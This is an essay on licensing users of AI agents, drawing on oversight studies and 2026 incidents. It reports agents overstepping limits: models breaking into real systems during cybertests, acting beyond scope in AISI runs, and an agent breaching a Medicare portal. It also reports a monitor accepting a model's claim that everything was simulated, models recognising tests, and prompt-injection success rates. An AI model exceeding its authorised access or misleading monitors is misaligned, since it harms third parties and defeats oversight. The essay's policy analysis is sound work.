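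### A new model starts a new record

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, reasonably assuming that an update leaves much of the driving unchanged. This is harder to assume when a developer replaces an entire model. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic recreated part of the situation and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the later Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The first version's record would have been a poor guide to the second version's behavior, which improved, and a future change could make it worse.

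Developers also can't always measure exposure. Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate requests from a customer's agent into a session, so it can count actions but not whole jobs, like a carmaker that can count turns of the steering wheel but not trips.

It is also less clear who is responsible for an agent. One company can own a robotaxi, run it and update its software. With an agent, a developer may train the model, a software supplier may build a product on it, and a third company may deploy the product. The developer cannot see much of the supplier's design, and the deployer cannot inspect the model. Someone who uses an agent at home has no operating organisation unless the supplier takes on that role.

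### What outside reviewers could establish

A regulator might try to make up for these gaps by having experts assess the model itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has done some of this work on Anthropic's models, and its reviews show how difficult the work is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), said their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted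 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Reassurance based on how little harm an AI agent can do stops holding as models improve. The American exemption for ultralights also depends on the machine being too weak to do much damage, but ultralights don't become more dangerous from year to year.

METR's access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That commercial reason is understandable, but outsiders cannot check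 a conclusion without its main evidence. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

In its report, Anthropic also notes that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Vehicle regulators had a version of the second problem when Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, but engineers had written that deception into the software, and investigators could look for it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control, so a safety standard would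 have to rely on judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

These reviews concern catastrophes, but most buyers have a more ordinary question. A firm choosing a bookkeeping agent wants to know how often the agent pays the wrong supplier. Someone could measure that by running it on several thousand old invoices and repeating the test for each new model. This test is worth running even if the question about catastrophes remains unsettled.

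### Does experience make people better supervisors?

If assessors cannot vouch for the agent, perhaps an experienced user can catch its mistakes. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is the work that follows one instruction.

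Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and start monitoring the whole job. That may be right, but the study did not record whether they interrupted at the right moments. Many interruptions had little to do with safety, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. The analysis covered people who had joined since mid-September 2025, so those with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day and were not typical users.

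A later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested whether people notice a dangerous step. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also ran an automated check on the same commands.

| Who blocked the command | Commands | Share |
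|---|---|---|
| Tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either or both | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, of which testers blocked only six. Having a person review the commands it allowed would therefore have caught about one in twenty of those it missed. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

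The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since its business customers ship about 25% more code changes with the automated check on, but neither point could easily explain such a wide gap. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the same problem at Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool. People stop reading requests carefully after they have seen enough of them.

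The experiment did not show whether training would help, but data from ordinary use hint that people's attention is most useful when they review a plan. People rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. They probably rejected some plans just because the plans were disappointing, but they do seem to think harder about one large decision than about each of many small ones.

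Knowledge of the work matters too. In Anthropic's study of expertise, 15% of sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of the novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. However, the study measured success rather than safety, and Claude rated people's expertise from the transcripts afterwards. Still, someone who knows what the result should look like is presumably more likely to spot a bad one.

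### Whose competence failed in 2026?

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The agent retrieved public and non-public files, though investigators had found no sign that it had accessed personal information.

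A user licence would have made a difference in OpenAI's Medicare breach only if the company's researchers had failed the test for it. They gave the agent a harmless goal, but it lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and nobody stopped it in time. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI fell short as both the agent's maker and its operating organisation.

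The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and announced an Australian task force. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes government plans that also place the duties on companies. A new regulator could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. Officials are considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that take no reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. The Australian Computer Society also wants capability requirements for individuals who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents.

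Four incidents involving Anthropic's models raise a harder question about users, because the people who set up the work made mistakes. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but the test environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

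These were specialists, and a general exam on AI would have been far below their level. A routine check would have been more useful, such as having a second person confirm that the network was disconnected. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the network had been disconnected. It has since set requirements for partners who test its models without the usual safeguards, which is closer to licensing an organisation than to licensing a user.

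Better instructions might also have helped, because none of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. With Mythos 5, clearer signs that the systems were real made no meaningful difference until the evidence was unambiguous. A careful user can therefore make some models safer, but cannot rely on this with every model.

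Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its later tests of possible safeguards had mixed results. The automated check used in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents that the company studied in depth. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

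The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had gone further and deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Granting that access was a user's decision and, in hindsight, a bad one, but it was standard practice among expert testers at the time. It would probably have counted as a correct answer on a licensing exam written that spring. The institute has since changed its practice.

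### The case for licensing users

Most users are less careful than a government laboratory. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Some users had presumably isolated the agent from anything valuable. Others may not have understood what they were allowing, and a short course could at least explain it.

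Carelessness matters more when other people bear the loss. A person whose agent deletes their own holiday photographs mostly harms themselves, as an ultralight pilot does, but an accountant's agent can expose the tax records of 200 clients who never agreed to the risk and may not know the agent exists.

A licence could also discourage deliberate misuse, since it would link the agent's actions to a named operator and the state could revoke it. AI companies already run similar schemes for their most capable hacking models, but a single public register would be harder to evade than separate company schemes.

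Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy. If developers followed that advice, people would stay in control and their competence would matter more, but this does not by itself establish that they need a licence.

### The case against

More than a billion people use AI. A one-hour test for each of them would take about 500,000 working years in total. Driving tests are a large burden too, but examiners know what drivers will do on the road. One agent user might be planning a holiday while another changes a hospital's rota, and an examiner would learn little about either user from a test broad enough for both.

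The evidence on expertise also counts against a general licence. Anthropic's researchers treated expertise as specific to the task. A senior engineer can be a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language. An accountant who has never written a program can be an expert at directing an agent to reconcile accounts. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for those in software. A compulsory programming exam would exclude many accountants and lawyers over a difference of five percentage points.

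No known test predicts who will use an agent safely. Even a good test would soon be outdated, because the products change. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default in Claude Code, which would have made a lesson on approving commands one by one outdated for many users.

A licence requirement would also exclude people who have much to gain from AI agents. Someone who struggles with official forms might use an agent to complete them, but a written exam would be an obstacle for that person, as an eye test would be for a blind robotaxi rider. Criminals could still avoid the requirement by running a downloadable model on their own computers.

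Anthropic opposes even a much milder rule, which would require people to approve every action. It argues that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment with the 1,053 testers supports the point. Chan and colleagues (2024), also cited in the study, examined identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. These could provide the record-keeping that comes with licensing without requiring anyone to take a test.

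The arguments against licensing everyone who uses an agent are strong, but they are weaker for people who give an agent control over others' money or records, because this group is smaller and it is easier to say what its members need to know.

### A bookkeeping agent that can pay bills

Suppose the owner of a joinery firm with eight employees buys a bookkeeping agent from a software supplier, which built it on a developer's model. Every Friday the agent matches about 50 invoices to orders and pays them from the firm's account. The four approaches to licensing would divide the work roughly as follows.

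| Approach | Owner | Software supplier | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the licence | Supply accurate records | Limit payments to known accounts and a maximum sum; hold anything else | Test each version and report its limits |
| Keep a full licence | Pass a general test; approve every payment | Explain each request; hold the payment if nobody answers | Train the model to ask when unsure |
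| Narrow the licence | Learn this product's permissions and how to check new bank details | Teach and test those skills; retrain owners after major changes | Tell the supplier what each update changes |
| License the organisation | Report suspicious payments | Hold a permit, monitor payments, keep logs and employ people who can intervene | Report incidents quickly and help the supplier return to an earlier version |

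Now suppose a fraudster emails the firm in the name of its usual timber merchant, giving new bank details and attaching an £8,400 invoice.

If the law requires no licence, the new account should fall outside the agent's domain, and the agent should hold the payment. Stopping there is fairly safe, because a timber bill can usually wait until Monday. But somebody must then decide whether the new details are genuine. If that person is the owner, she is in the same position as the wedding guest whose car stops five kilometres from home. The waiver works properly only if the supplier checks the account or the owner can leave the bill unpaid until somebody else does.

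Under a full licence, the owner approves each of the 50 payments, and the false one might be last on the list. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands at that stage. She might do better, since it is her money and she knows what timber she ordered, but she might also approve the payment because she recognises the merchant's name. Her licence would show that she had once learned about invoice fraud, but she would probably have heard of it without a licence.

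A narrow licence would make better use of her knowledge. The agent would pay familiar accounts by itself and ask her only about new or changed ones, perhaps twice a month. She would train mainly by ringing the merchant on a number she already had, and the supplier could test her now and then with a fake change of details. That would take minutes and test the one thing she still has to do. The software would have to catch duplicate payments to familiar accounts, because the agent would not ask her about those.

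A licensed supplier could notice something that no single owner can, such as the same new bank account appearing at 40 customers in one week, and block that account for all of them. But one bad update could send wrong payments from every customer's account on the same day. If the regulator suspended the supplier's permit, thousands of firms might be unable to pay wages through the supplier, so the permit should require a way for customers to make payments manually.

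The developer's part is hardest for the owner to judge. A stranger can write an email that makes an agent follow the stranger's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models with the automated check on, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with a comparable setting. The 3/*n* rule would put the true success rate for Anthropic's models below about 0.4%, but it assumes independent attempts, and the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. The joinery's owner cannot run such a test, but her supplier can, and it should do so again before moving her payments to a new model.
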